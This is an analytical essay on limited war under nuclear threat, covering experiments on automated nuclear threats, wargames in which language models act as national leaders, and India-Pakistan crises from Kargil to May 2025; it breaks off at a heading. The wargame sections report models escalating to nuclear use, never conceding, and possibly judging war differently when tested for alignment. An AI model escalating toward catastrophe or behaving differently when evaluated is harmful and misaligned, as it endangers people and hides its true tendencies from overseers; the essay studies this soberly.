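In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked whether a nuclear threat works better when a machine would carry it out. Schelling had pointed out that a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer that launches automatically doesn't weigh the consequences. Switching it on resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of Chicken. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Dead Hand, during the Cold War. If sensors had detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and the system had lost contact with the leadership, it would have passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

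In the experiment, all respondents first read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In this version, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but didn't mention nuclear weapons. Some respondents then read that Putin had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so, and that he would make the final decision. Others read the same threat, except that an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected the attack.

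Making the threat explicit had the largest effect. Among 800 British adults surveyed in September 2023, 35% thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning and 56% after an explicit threat, while support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54% to 45%. Automation added to both effects. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the computer was in charge than when Putin was, and the share strongly opposed to crossing the line was 20% with the computer in charge, compared with 10.9% with Putin.

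Some of that came from the wording, because the automated version included a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence and repeated the experiment on about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to back down.

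They then put the scenario to 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. The MPs gave almost the same chance of nuclear use whether Putin or the computer was in charge (38.5% and 39.1%), but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate because nobody can bargain with a machine, or that they thought an automated launch system would be an easier excuse to give voters for backing down. Either is possible, but the experiment didn't test them, and a difference of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale is small.

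Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, summarise the study as finding that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Among the public, the evidence for greater credibility is strong and the evidence for backing down is weaker, while the reverse is true among MPs.

This bears on limited war because the nuclear threat is meant to protect a conventional invasion. On the brinkmanship reading, a state that can make nuclear war look more likely can get away with more aggression below the nuclear level, and automation would be a new way to make it look more likely. This would be harder in practice than in the experiment, which told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government could bluff, as Schram objected to Powell's model, and its target would have to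 guess whether the system was on. A leader who automated would also have to accept the risk of an accidental launch. The British public thought such a launch over 13 percentage points more likely with automation, although the MPs saw no significant difference.

Human players in wargames have not always shown restraint. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack into a rival's nuclear command system during a crisis. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. Cyberattacks, like drones, put no crew at risk, so what a weapon threatens seems to matter at least as much as whether it has a crew. Drones that can find mobile launchers may provoke a rival, or tempt their owner to attack, in a way that a Predator on a surveillance flight does not.

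### Language models in the leader's chair

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the decision-makers of different nations, while another model wrote the consequences of their moves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that every model escalated early on. Peaceful moves outnumbered hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally made sudden violent moves, including the use of nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported similar results for 12 newer models.

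Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and human national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. They were also easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. The models in these early studies are long out of date, but the comparison is still valuable because most later simulations have no human players.

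Kenneth Payne's study at King's College London is the most detailed of the 2026 simulations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear superpower. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one ahead in nuclear weapons and the other in conventional forces.

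On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ran from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the values Payne had given them, which ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Once a model reached the nuclear options, there was a 5% to 15% chance each time that an "accident" would replace its choice with a more extreme one. The rival saw the result but could not tell that it was unintended.

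Every game included nuclear threats, and by Payne's count 95% included the use of nuclear weapons. That count may be a little high because it includes every choice from a limited nuclear strike upward, and two of those options threaten an attack on cities without carrying it out. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides had been told to expect an imminent first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a slightly or considerably less extreme option.

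Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. In the nine games without a deadline, it lost to every other model it met, and the most extreme action it took in a game had a median value of 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In the 12 games with a deadline, its median was 900, and it won six of the eight it played. It crossed the threshold that Payne counts as nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. One scenario included a warning of the regime's destruction and the line "all options must be considered".

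Escalation depended as much on the model as on the crisis. In a scenario about keeping allies loyal, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2, playing against itself in the same scenario, did no more in 40 turns than announce that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom worked on any of the models, with the other side de-escalating only 25% of the time.

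### What the models did short of nuclear war

For limited war, the choices at the bottom of the list matter more than the nuclear ones. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which start at a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest choice any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times (6.9% of all choices). Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have left models able to escalate but not to concede.

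A simpler explanation is that a model that never concedes may just be playing well under the game's rules, as a human player might. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins outright. Suppose one model orders limited air strikes, worth 60, and the other a formal protest, worth 3. The second model loses territory, and would lose more if it conceded. Heavy fighting wears down both armies, but players get no credit for cities left standing. The scenarios also discourage backing down. In the one about allies, players are told that backing down will look like weakness and lose them their partners.

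Payne's analysis concentrates on the nuclear levels and doesn't break down how often the models chose each of the eleven options between peace and nuclear threats. GPT-5.2, the most restrained of the three models, averaged 78 in the open-ended games, close to the value for a full-scale conventional assault. But that average is a poor guide to its typical choice, because the scale runs to 1,000 and one limited nuclear strike, at 450, counts as much as nine border incursions at 50 each. The best example of a contained conflict is GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which the losing side gave up territory slowly for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. By the end it had lost about a tenth of what would have decided the game.

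The drone raid on the fuel depot doesn't fit well anywhere on the list of options. An attack on "installations deep in opponent territory" scores 90, above a full-scale assault by combined forces at 80. That order makes sense for bombers in 1960 but very little sense for a few Hornets. No option distinguishes crewed from uncrewed forces, so the games can't show whether models share the officers' restraint over a lost machine. Each game also starts with a crisis under way and one side named as the aggressor, so it can show how a model fights a confrontation but not whether it would start one, which is what matters for the threshold for force.

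Other work in 2026 has widened the range of tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) examines how models calibrate risk and frame their arguments in geopolitical simulations. The title of a September paper, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), suggests a problem with all such tests. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, a simulation may not show what it would recommend to a defence ministry. The model could be more or less aggressive as a real adviser than as a simulated leader.

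### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He is more concerned that armed forces already use AI to support decisions and are likely to use it to judge escalation and choose targets. In that role, a model's tendencies would matter only to the extent that leaders follow its advice.

To take another invented example, suppose a president would use force in 20% of crises without an adviser, and the adviser recommends force in 60%. If the president adopts the adviser's view a quarter of the time, force follows in 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60%, or 30% of crises. If the president does so one time in twenty, the figure is 22%. The simulations address only how often the adviser recommends force, and even there the models were asked to win a contest as a head of state, not to brief one. They don't measure how often a president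 follows the advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer too easily to a computer and stop checking its conclusions. Schwartz and Horowitz describe one case of resisting a computer and one of trusting it, both from 1983. In September a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the report on. The Soviets also had a program called VRYAN for estimating the risk of an American first strike. They fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing fears. Although they used the program only for advice, its results contributed to their decision to put nuclear forces on higher alert during a NATO exercise that autumn.

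An adviser can also influence a leader by leaving options out. If a model that never picks a concession as a player never lists one as an adviser either, the mildest option the leader sees is a protest. An experienced staff would notice the gap if it had more than a few minutes. Rivals can't check each other's advisers for such omissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no method exists for verifying that a military model won't recommend catastrophic escalation, so two governments could sign an agreement and still have reason to worry about each other's software.

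Lin-Greenberg's design could measure how often people give way to a language model's advice. Researchers would rerun the Dakastan scenario with a few dozen teams of officers and give half of them a language model to consult. They could tell some of the models that a deadline was close, since this changed GPT-5.2's behavior. If the drone teams with a model proposed strikes and the drone teams without one did not, AI would have weakened the restraint that uncrewed aircraft seem to bring.

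## India and Pakistan, 1999 to 2019

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, went through five crises between 1999 and 2019, and much of what scholars believe about limited war between nuclear powers comes from studying them. The first, at Kargil, was one of only two direct conventional wars between nuclear-armed states, as Wise notes in *Brinksmanship in the Kargil Heights*, a Leiden University thesis. The other was the Soviet-Chinese border conflict of 1969.

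The conflict between India and Pakistan is mainly over Kashmir, which both have claimed since independence in 1947. A ceasefire boundary called the Line of Control divides the region. India sees its control of a Muslim-majority state as proof that it is secular, while Pakistan, founded as a homeland for the region's Muslims, regards itself as incomplete without Kashmir. Armed groups based in Pakistan, chiefly Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, attack targets in India. India blames the Pakistani state, which usually denies responsibility.

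India and Pakistan are the only nuclear rivals that combine proximity, a direct territorial dispute and terrorism. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, points out that the United States is far from both Russia and China and has no direct territorial dispute with either. India and China dispute a border, but China does not use terrorism against Indians. Lessons from Kashmir may therefore not carry over to Taiwan or the Baltic.

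### Kargil, 1999

In February 1999, nine months after both countries tested nuclear weapons, the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took a bus to Lahore and signed an agreement on reducing nuclear risks with his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. Meanwhile, Pakistani soldiers in civilian clothes were occupying Indian mountain posts that both armies usually left empty in winter. They took a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, according to Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, and could threaten the road that supplies Indian troops in Ladakh. Pakistan claimed the men were Kashmiri militants.

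Indian commanders first thought there were about 100 intruders, but within weeks they raised their estimate to more than 800. Many soldiers died in infantry attacks up bare slopes, so in late May the government sent in the air force, with orders not to cross the Line of Control. Pilots obeyed, although this left them more exposed to ground fire, as Ganguly reports in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2008). In the 1965 Kashmir war, by contrast, India attacked across the border into Punjab within a week.

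On 31 May Pakistan's foreign secretary said, "We will not hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal" to defend the country's territory. Most observers took this as a veiled nuclear threat. Bruce Riedel, a White House aide at the time, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear weapons. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, maintained that the weapons were not operational.

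By late June India had retaken the most important heights. Sharif flew to Washington on 4 July hoping for a face-saving deal, but President Bill Clinton told him to withdraw and offered only to take a personal interest in restarting talks. The fighting, which killed more than 1,000 people, ended later that month.

### Two crises without an Indian strike

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament while it was in session and killed nine people. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed and sent nearly 800,000 troops toward the border, according to Yusuf and Zeb (2026) in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*. Pakistan's army was in place first because its peacetime bases are closer to the border. India built up its numerical advantage slowly. By Kapur's figures, it needed about three weeks to field 25 divisions against Pakistan's 21, and about six weeks to field 28.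 Long before then India had lost the element of surprise, and American diplomats were pressing both sides to stop.

Yusuf and Zeb write that India planned a commando operation across the Line of Control for January 2002 but called it off. In May, gunmen killed more than 30 people, mostly soldiers' wives and children, at an army camp at Kaluchak. India moved fighter squadrons and warships forward but again did not attack. Mines, accidents and shelling killed several hundred Indian soldiers during the ten-month standoff.

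Pakistan's nuclear signals were mixed. On 1 January India and Pakistan exchanged their annual lists of nuclear sites as usual. Later that month General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear programme, told visiting Italian scientists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. Yusuf, who later served as Pakistan's national security adviser, and Zeb saw this as partly reassuring because all four conditions were extreme. In late May Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days.

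The United States needed Pakistan's bases and supply routes for its war in Afghanistan and pressured both governments. Musharraf, who was now president, promised in a televised speech that no group would use Pakistani soil for terrorism. Attacks subsided by June, and India began sending its troops home in October.

Each government then said it had won. *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, a 2004 essay by Krepon, records the reactions. Musharraf boasted of defeating an enemy without fighting, and Vajpayee said the message to Pakistan was working. Retired Indian officers were furious about a mobilisation that had "achieved so little with so much", in the words of one member of the security establishment. The Indian army later developed a doctrine, Cold Start, for seizing Pakistani territory quickly and bargaining with it.

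The next provocation, in November 2008, was much deadlier. Ten Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen landed in Mumbai by boat and killed 166 people in hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre over three days. India considered striking the group's camps but took no military action. Shivshankar Menon, then foreign secretary, later explained that a strike would have turned the world's attention from the attack to another quarrel between India and Pakistan. The most dangerous signal came from a hoax caller who posed as India's foreign minister and threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on alert in response. The crisis faded after Pakistan, under American pressure, arrested several of the group's leaders.

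### Across the line, 2016 and 2019

On 18 September 2016 four gunmen killed 19 soldiers at an Indian army base at Uri, in Kashmir. Eleven days later India announced that commandos had crossed the Line of Control at night and raided the "launch pads" where militants gather before infiltrating. The commandos went on foot and, by most accounts, no more than about three kilometres. The Indian press reported dozens of militants killed. Pakistan said that nobody had crossed and that two of its soldiers had died in cross-border fire. Its defence minister had remarked that Pakistan did not keep its tactical nuclear weapons as showpieces. But an Indian general announced that the operation was over, and Pakistan had no need to retaliate for a raid it denied. In Carson's theory of secret war, the attacker hides its action and the victim plays along, which helps prevent escalation. Pakistan's denial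 had the same calming effect even though India had publicised the raid.

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber from Jaish-e-Mohammed killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Twelve days later Indian Mirage 2000 jets launched guided glide bombs at what India called a training camp near Balakot, about 50 kilometres beyond the Line of Control. Balakot is in undisputed Pakistani territory, which Indian aircraft had not attacked since the 1971 war. Indian officials claimed that the strike killed about 300 militants. Pakistan said it killed nobody, and later satellite photographs showed the buildings still standing and craters among the trees nearby.

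The next day Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs on open ground near Indian military posts, and Pakistan said they had missed the posts on purpose. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot. Indian air defences also shot down one of their own helicopters by mistake, killing six people aboard and one on the ground. Pakistan publicised a meeting of the committee that controls its nuclear weapons, and its prime minister, Imran Khan, asked whether either side could risk a miscalculation with the weapons they had. American, Saudi and Emirati officials urged calm. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and the crisis ended.

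In 1999 India bombed only its own side of the Line of Control, but in 2019 it bombed outside Kashmir altogether. Its threshold for using force had also fallen. It launched no strike after some 166 people died in the 2008 Mumbai attacks, but it carried out a raid after 19 soldiers died at Uri in 2016 and an air attack after 40 police died at Pulwama in 2019. However, most of the Mumbai victims were civilians, and governments may find it easier to avenge soldiers and police with limited attacks.

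Neither strike led to a larger war, but that is weak evidence that such strikes are safe. Even if each had a 50% chance of starting one, there would still be a 25% chance that neither did. Luck also played some part at Balakot, where the crisis may have stayed small partly because an accurate weapon missed. If the bombs had killed 300 people, Pakistan would have found it much harder to respond by bombing only open ground. If the captured pilot had died, India could have escalated, since it had missiles ready and its public was furious.

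### Did nuclear weapons cause the crises or contain them?

Kapur argues that nuclear weapons made South Asia more violent. Pakistan, which wants to change the region's borders, can provoke a stronger India because the danger of nuclear escalation discourages India from retaliating at full scale. That danger also attracts foreign mediators, who might get Pakistan a better deal over Kashmir than it could win alone. *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*, Kapur's 2008 article, adds that over the longer term, repeated provocations pushed India toward a more aggressive military posture.

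Ganguly has two replies. One is that other events of the time could also explain the violence in Kashmir. Pakistan's support for militants there did grow along with its nuclear arsenal, but at the end of the 1980s the Soviet war in Afghanistan also ended, freeing fighters and money, and Kashmiris rose against Indian misrule. The same objection applies to Bailo and Goldsmith's comparison of this rivalry with its statistical twin, which shows conflict rising sharply after 1990, about when the uprising began.

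Ganguly's other reply is about how the crises ended. In 1999 India had two strike corps ready in Punjab, an angry public, an election coming and a government that had just defied world opinion by testing nuclear weapons, yet it kept the war to one sector. Ganguly finds world opinion and American pressure too weak to explain this and concludes that fear of nuclear escalation held India back. Ganguly more or less admits that this is an argument by elimination, since no Indian leader publicly gave that reason. The argument also gives little attention to the possibility that India gained from restraint. By fighting only on its own side of the Line of Control, India kept the Americans firmly against Pakistan, and some scholars whom Wise discusses treat American diplomacy as a necessary cause of the outcome.

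Devin Hagerty, who wrote *Fearful Symmetry* with Ganguly, agrees that nuclear weapons kept the crises limited. In 1998 Hagerty had gone further and called it an iron law that "nuclear weapon states do not fight wars with one another". The Kargil war contradicted that law within a year, leaving the more modest claim that wars between nuclear states stay small.

Much of this dispute is about two different quantities. Kapur mostly explains why crises keep happening, and Ganguly and Hagerty why they don't escalate, so nuclear weapons could have raised *n* and lowered *p*. The remaining disagreement is over whether *p* will stay low. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, was the most pessimistic about this. He thought that controlling escalation depended on rational leaders, reliable communication and a correct reading of the enemy, and he found all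 three lacking. During the 2001-02 crisis, the two armies did not use their hotline. He also argued that extremists in both countries would welcome a crisis as an opportunity, and that two governments that both think they won at brinkmanship are likely to try it again.

Insiders are more confident. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, writes that leaders on both sides have managed escalation "rather adeptly". Yusuf and Zeb find no public evidence that Pakistan took any of the steps that would have to precede nuclear use in the crises since 2001, and they dismiss much of the supposed signalling as noise aimed largely at Washington. The agreement between two rival establishments is some evidence for this view, but both have an interest in seeming responsible, and both rely on the same few crises, all of which ended well.

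Krepon also saw in 2004 that India's growing air superiority and new, accurate cruise missiles suited a limited war but could also lead to a nuclear one. Losing too much of its air force was one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines, and nobody outside Pakistan knew how much was too much. Accurate aircraft were also the best means of destroying Pakistan's nuclear forces, which were kept at a few known bases. If Pakistan scattered its missiles to protect them, India might mistake this for preparation to fire.

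### One war that fits both readings

Watterson's 2017 study tests the red-line and brinkmanship readings on Kargil, where the same events easily support both. On the red-line reading, Pakistan's generals seized the frozen ridges because they knew nobody would start a nuclear war over them. India knew this too, so it fought back hard, and it won because it was stronger. On the brinkmanship reading, the generals were counting on India's fear of escalation. That fear led India to keep its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, and Pakistan hinted at nuclear use to frighten Washington into stepping in.

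Both accounts explain the intrusion, but each leaves something else unexplained. On the red-line reading, nuclear war was out of the question, so nuclear weapons can't explain why India fought uphill instead of opening a second front. Watterson attributes that choice to military and diplomatic concerns, and Wise objects that the red-line reading then explains only the start of the war. Brinkmanship explains India's caution, but it also implies that Pakistan should have gained something from its willingness to run risks, and Pakistan gained nothing.

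Scholars disagree about where the line is beyond which a limited conflict is likely to spiral. Some place it between militant attacks and conventional fighting, but the Kargil war did not spiral even though India learned within weeks that it was fighting Pakistani regulars. Watterson places it at threats to a state's vital interests, such as its survival or core territory. That fits Kargil better, though it leaves a very wide range of military action that leaders may think is safe.

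Bell and Macdonald call Kargil a "staircase" crisis: Pakistan had some reason to use nuclear weapons first, but both sides could escalate or de-escalate one step at a time. In such a crisis, they expect the conventional balance to decide the result, as it did at Kargil.

Choosing between these accounts requires knowing what the planners believed about the nuclear risk, and their testimony is unreliable. Ganguly describes Musharraf's memoir as self-exculpatory, and the participants contradict one another even on whether Sharif understood the plan. One account may describe how Pakistan planned and the other how India fought.

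### Better weapons or bolder leaders?

None of the five crises depended on AI or armed drones, so they show the effects of ordinary precision. The case that precision mattered starts with India's position in 2002. The Strategist's *India and Pakistan* describes a choice between putting up with attacks and retaliating on a scale that risked nuclear war, because Pakistan's army was strong enough to punish a smaller response. Ganguly cites evidence that India then lacked the mobile forces, weapons and night-vision equipment for quick raids on militant camps. By 2016 its commandos could make such raids. By 2019 it had the SPICE, an Israeli glide bomb that steers by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the target. The bomb can fly about 60 kilometres, so jets could hit Balakot without flying near it. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis*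 says more generally that greater accuracy has made such standoff weapons more usable.

Other facts point toward politics. In 1999 India dropped a few laser-guided bombs on Pakistani positions at Kargil, but only on its own side of the Line of Control. The 2016 raid did not depend on any remarkable weapon. India's foreign secretary told a parliamentary committee that autumn that the army had carried out limited operations across the line before, but the government's decision to announce one was new. The desire for public credit gives a leader a reason to strike that does not depend on better bombs, and the 2019 Balakot attack came weeks before a general election. Campaigning that April, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India no longer feared Pakistan's nuclear threats, and asked whether India was saving its own bomb for Diwali, a festival known for fireworks. Arif, writing from a Pakistani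 perspective in *Escalation and Restraint*, complains that Modi's government has often dismissed Pakistan's arsenal as a bluff.

A writer in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn asks whether India's policy is now trapped in the anti-Pakistan rhetoric of Modi's party, the BJP. The party alone can't explain India's greater willingness to use force, since Vajpayee also led a BJP government during Kargil and the 2001-02 standoff. More likely explanations are Modi's own style, anger left over from 2002 and 2008, and the United States' reduced need for Pakistan. The 2016 raid may also have played a part, because it drew no reprisal and gave the government some reason to think it could go further.

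Politics probably mattered more than precision in the decision to strike, while precision mattered more in how far the strike reached. When India changed its behaviour in 2016, it used soldiers on foot. It could have attacked Balakot with older bombs, but only by sending jets much deeper into defended airspace. The government might well have refused to take that risk, since an Indian pilot was captured the next day even though he was flying close to the Line of Control. After February 2019 the Indian air force had good reason to want weapons that did not expose pilots to capture.

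## The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025

By 2025 India and Pakistan could each strike the other from well inside their own airspace, and they did so over four days in May. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, wrote the first careful reconstruction, the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), 18 days after the ceasefire. Clary calls the conflict a near-war because it killed fewer than 200 people, far short of the usual threshold of 1,000 deaths for a war. But for the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India, and the two fought each other with drones on a significant scale.

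### From Pahalgam to the first strikes

On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, a little-known group, claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan but released little evidence, and Pakistan denied any involvement. Joshua White, a former American official, writes in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) that few people abroad asked for more evidence. Over the previous decade, India's partners had come to presume Pakistani guilt because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. White thinks this presumption gives India more freedom to act, but also leads Indians to expect a strike before an investigation.

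By Clary's account, nobody was debating whether India would attack after Pahalgam, only how and on what scale. The victims were civilians, and fewer than a sixth as many people died as in the Mumbai attacks of 2008. This counts against the idea that India held back after Mumbai because most of the dead were civilians.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in an operation it called Sindoor, which took 23 minutes according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. Five sites were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and two were just across the border from Indian-administered Kashmir. The army appears to have hit these seven with guided artillery shells and munitions dropped by drones. The air force hit the other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur in Pakistani Punjab, with cruise missiles and glide bombs. Both places had been linked for decades to Lashkar-e-Taiba and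 Jaish-e-Mohammed, and India had not attacked so deep in Punjab since the 1971 war.

India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists. Pakistan said 40 civilians had died, though Rabia Akhtar's *Escalation Gone Meta* (Belfer Center, 2025) gives Pakistan's figure as 31. Clary doubts India's number because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and was reportedly moving people out of likely targets. Clary reads the strikes mainly as a signal that no part of Pakistan was off limits.

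India tried to keep that signal limited. *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026) reports that India hit no Pakistani military targets and that Indian officials told Pakistan so. Avoiding military targets meant leaving Pakistan's air defences alone, and the Indian air force lost several aircraft within hours. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six. Clary found evidence for up to four. According to the Indian news site The Wire, a later study by the CHPM, a Swiss military history centre, found visual proof of three: a French-made Rafale, a Mirage 2000, and either a MiG-29 or an Su-30. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, counts at least two confirmed losses. At the time, India wouldn't say whether it had lost any aircraft, but said all its pilots were safe.

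The wrecks fell in India, and Clary found no evidence that a crewed aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace during the four days. According to the Swiss study, Pakistani fighters kept their radars off while an early-warning aircraft far to the rear sent targeting data to their missiles. Indian planners had also thought that the version of the missile sold to Pakistan, the Chinese PL-15, had a range of 150 kilometres, but its actual range was 200. Other analysts attribute some of the losses to ground-based missiles.

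The Swiss study needs some care because its author, Adrien Fontanellaz, also wrote half of an anniversary paper published with an Indian air-power think tank, Naik and Fontanellaz (2026), *When Strategy Met Geopolitics*, whose preface says that the two articles "highlight a rising India". The study is critical of India's performance on the first night, which is evidence of honesty, but it judges the last night very favourably. Ladwig relies on the study for many details, so the two are not independent sources.

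Clary thinks the crisis could have ended on 7 May. India had punished Pakistan, Pakistan had shot down some of India's best aircraft, and each government had something to boast about. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that this wasn't enough.

### Two nights of drones

On the night of 7 May, according to India, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places in northern and western India. Most of the drones were cheap and basic, and seem to have been meant to clutter Indian radar and make air-defence batteries switch on and reveal themselves. Pakistan denied making any attack until the last night of the conflict.

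India replied the next morning with Israeli-made Harpys and Harops, loitering munitions that circle until they find a target to dive into. It also sent British-made target drones as decoys. India said it had knocked out an air-defence radar at Lahore, and stressed that it had answered "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistan reported attacks or interceptions at 11 sites, and said four soldiers were injured and one civilian was killed.

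The next night was similar. Pakistan sent more drones, and India said it attacked four air-defence sites and destroyed one radar. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 48 Indian drones between that evening and noon. If both claims were true, India lost 48 drones and destroyed one radar. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the number of air defences neutralised "almost negligible" compared with the number of drones launched. Ladwig rates the loitering munitions more highly, and thinks they gave Indian aircraft more freedom on the last night, partly by making Pakistani crews reluctant to switch on their radars.

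Sources disagree on how many drones Pakistan launched. Ladwig repeats the Swiss estimate of more than 300 on the first night and about 600 on the second. The Australian air force's Air and Space Power Centre (2025) describes a wave of 300 to 400 against 26 places and reports India's assessment that it engaged about 600 in the whole conflict. The sources agree that few got through, and India admitted limited damage at four sites.

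Meanwhile the armies were shelling each other along the Line of Control, where a truce had held since 2021. More than 50 people died there, many of them villagers, and Clary thinks they may account for most of the conflict's deaths. The shelling, which needed no new technology, got much less attention abroad than the drones did.

### The last night and the last morning

On 9 May the American government received what officials described to CNN as alarming intelligence. Around 9:30 that evening, Indian time, Vice President J. D. Vance phoned Modi to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. Clary doesn't know what the intelligence was. It could have been about preparations to fire ballistic missiles, or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

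The order of events over the next 18 hours matters for any explanation of how the conflict ended. The table below converts Clary's chronology to Indian time and adds the second wave of Indian strikes, which Ladwig and the Swiss study report.

| Indian time, 10 May | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after midnight | Indian defences intercept something near Sirsa, about 130 km inside India, probably a Pakistani Fatah-II ballistic missile |
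| From 1:40 am | India reports high-speed missiles aimed at its air bases in Punjab |
| About 2:15 am | Pakistan's military spokesman claims, without evidence, that India has fired missiles that landed on its own territory |
| 2 to 5 am | First Indian wave hits Nur Khan, beside Pakistan's army headquarters city, and other bases |
| 8 am | Reuters reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons |
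| By 8:30 am | Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 9:15 am | Pakistan's head of military operations phones his Indian counterpart, who does not pick up |
| About 10 am | Second Indian wave hits the bases at Sargodha, Jacobabad and Bholari |
| About 11 am | India says it will not escalate if Pakistan does not; Pakistan's defence minister says there is no nuclear meeting |
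| 3:30 pm | The two heads of operations agree on a ceasefire |
| 5:25 pm | President Donald Trump announces it |

In May 2025, Clary treated the Indian strikes on at least 11 sites as having taken place in a single night. If the later timing is right, India attacked again about 45 minutes after Pakistan's army had tried to call.

Sources disagree about how much the strikes achieved. According to The Wire's summary, missiles put Sargodha out of action and India won "clear air superiority" over much of Pakistan. But Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on satellite imagery cited by Clary, judged that the bases had some damage but were not disabled, and pictures showed repairs under way at Sargodha by the next day. India's air superiority was also limited, since its pilots still launched weapons from their own side of the border. Pakistan's ballistic missiles and large Turkish-designed drones left no damage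 that outsiders could see, but the drones' warheads were perhaps a tenth the size of a cruise missile's, so a hit would be easy to miss in satellite images.

In May 2025 a rumour spread that India had hit a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills near Sargodha. India denied it, and Clary found almost no evidence for it, concluding that India "may have been knocking" on the nuclear door but remained several doors away. The most worrying update is Ladwig's report that satellite pictures later confirmed strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near Murid and Sargodha, the second of which is reputed to hold some of Pakistan's warheads. There is no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear weapons, but the strikes are hard to reconcile with Ladwig's own summary that India deliberately avoided "nuclear-adjacent targets". A government that sees such an entrance hit can't be sure that the next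 missile isn't meant for the weapons inside.

### What AI did

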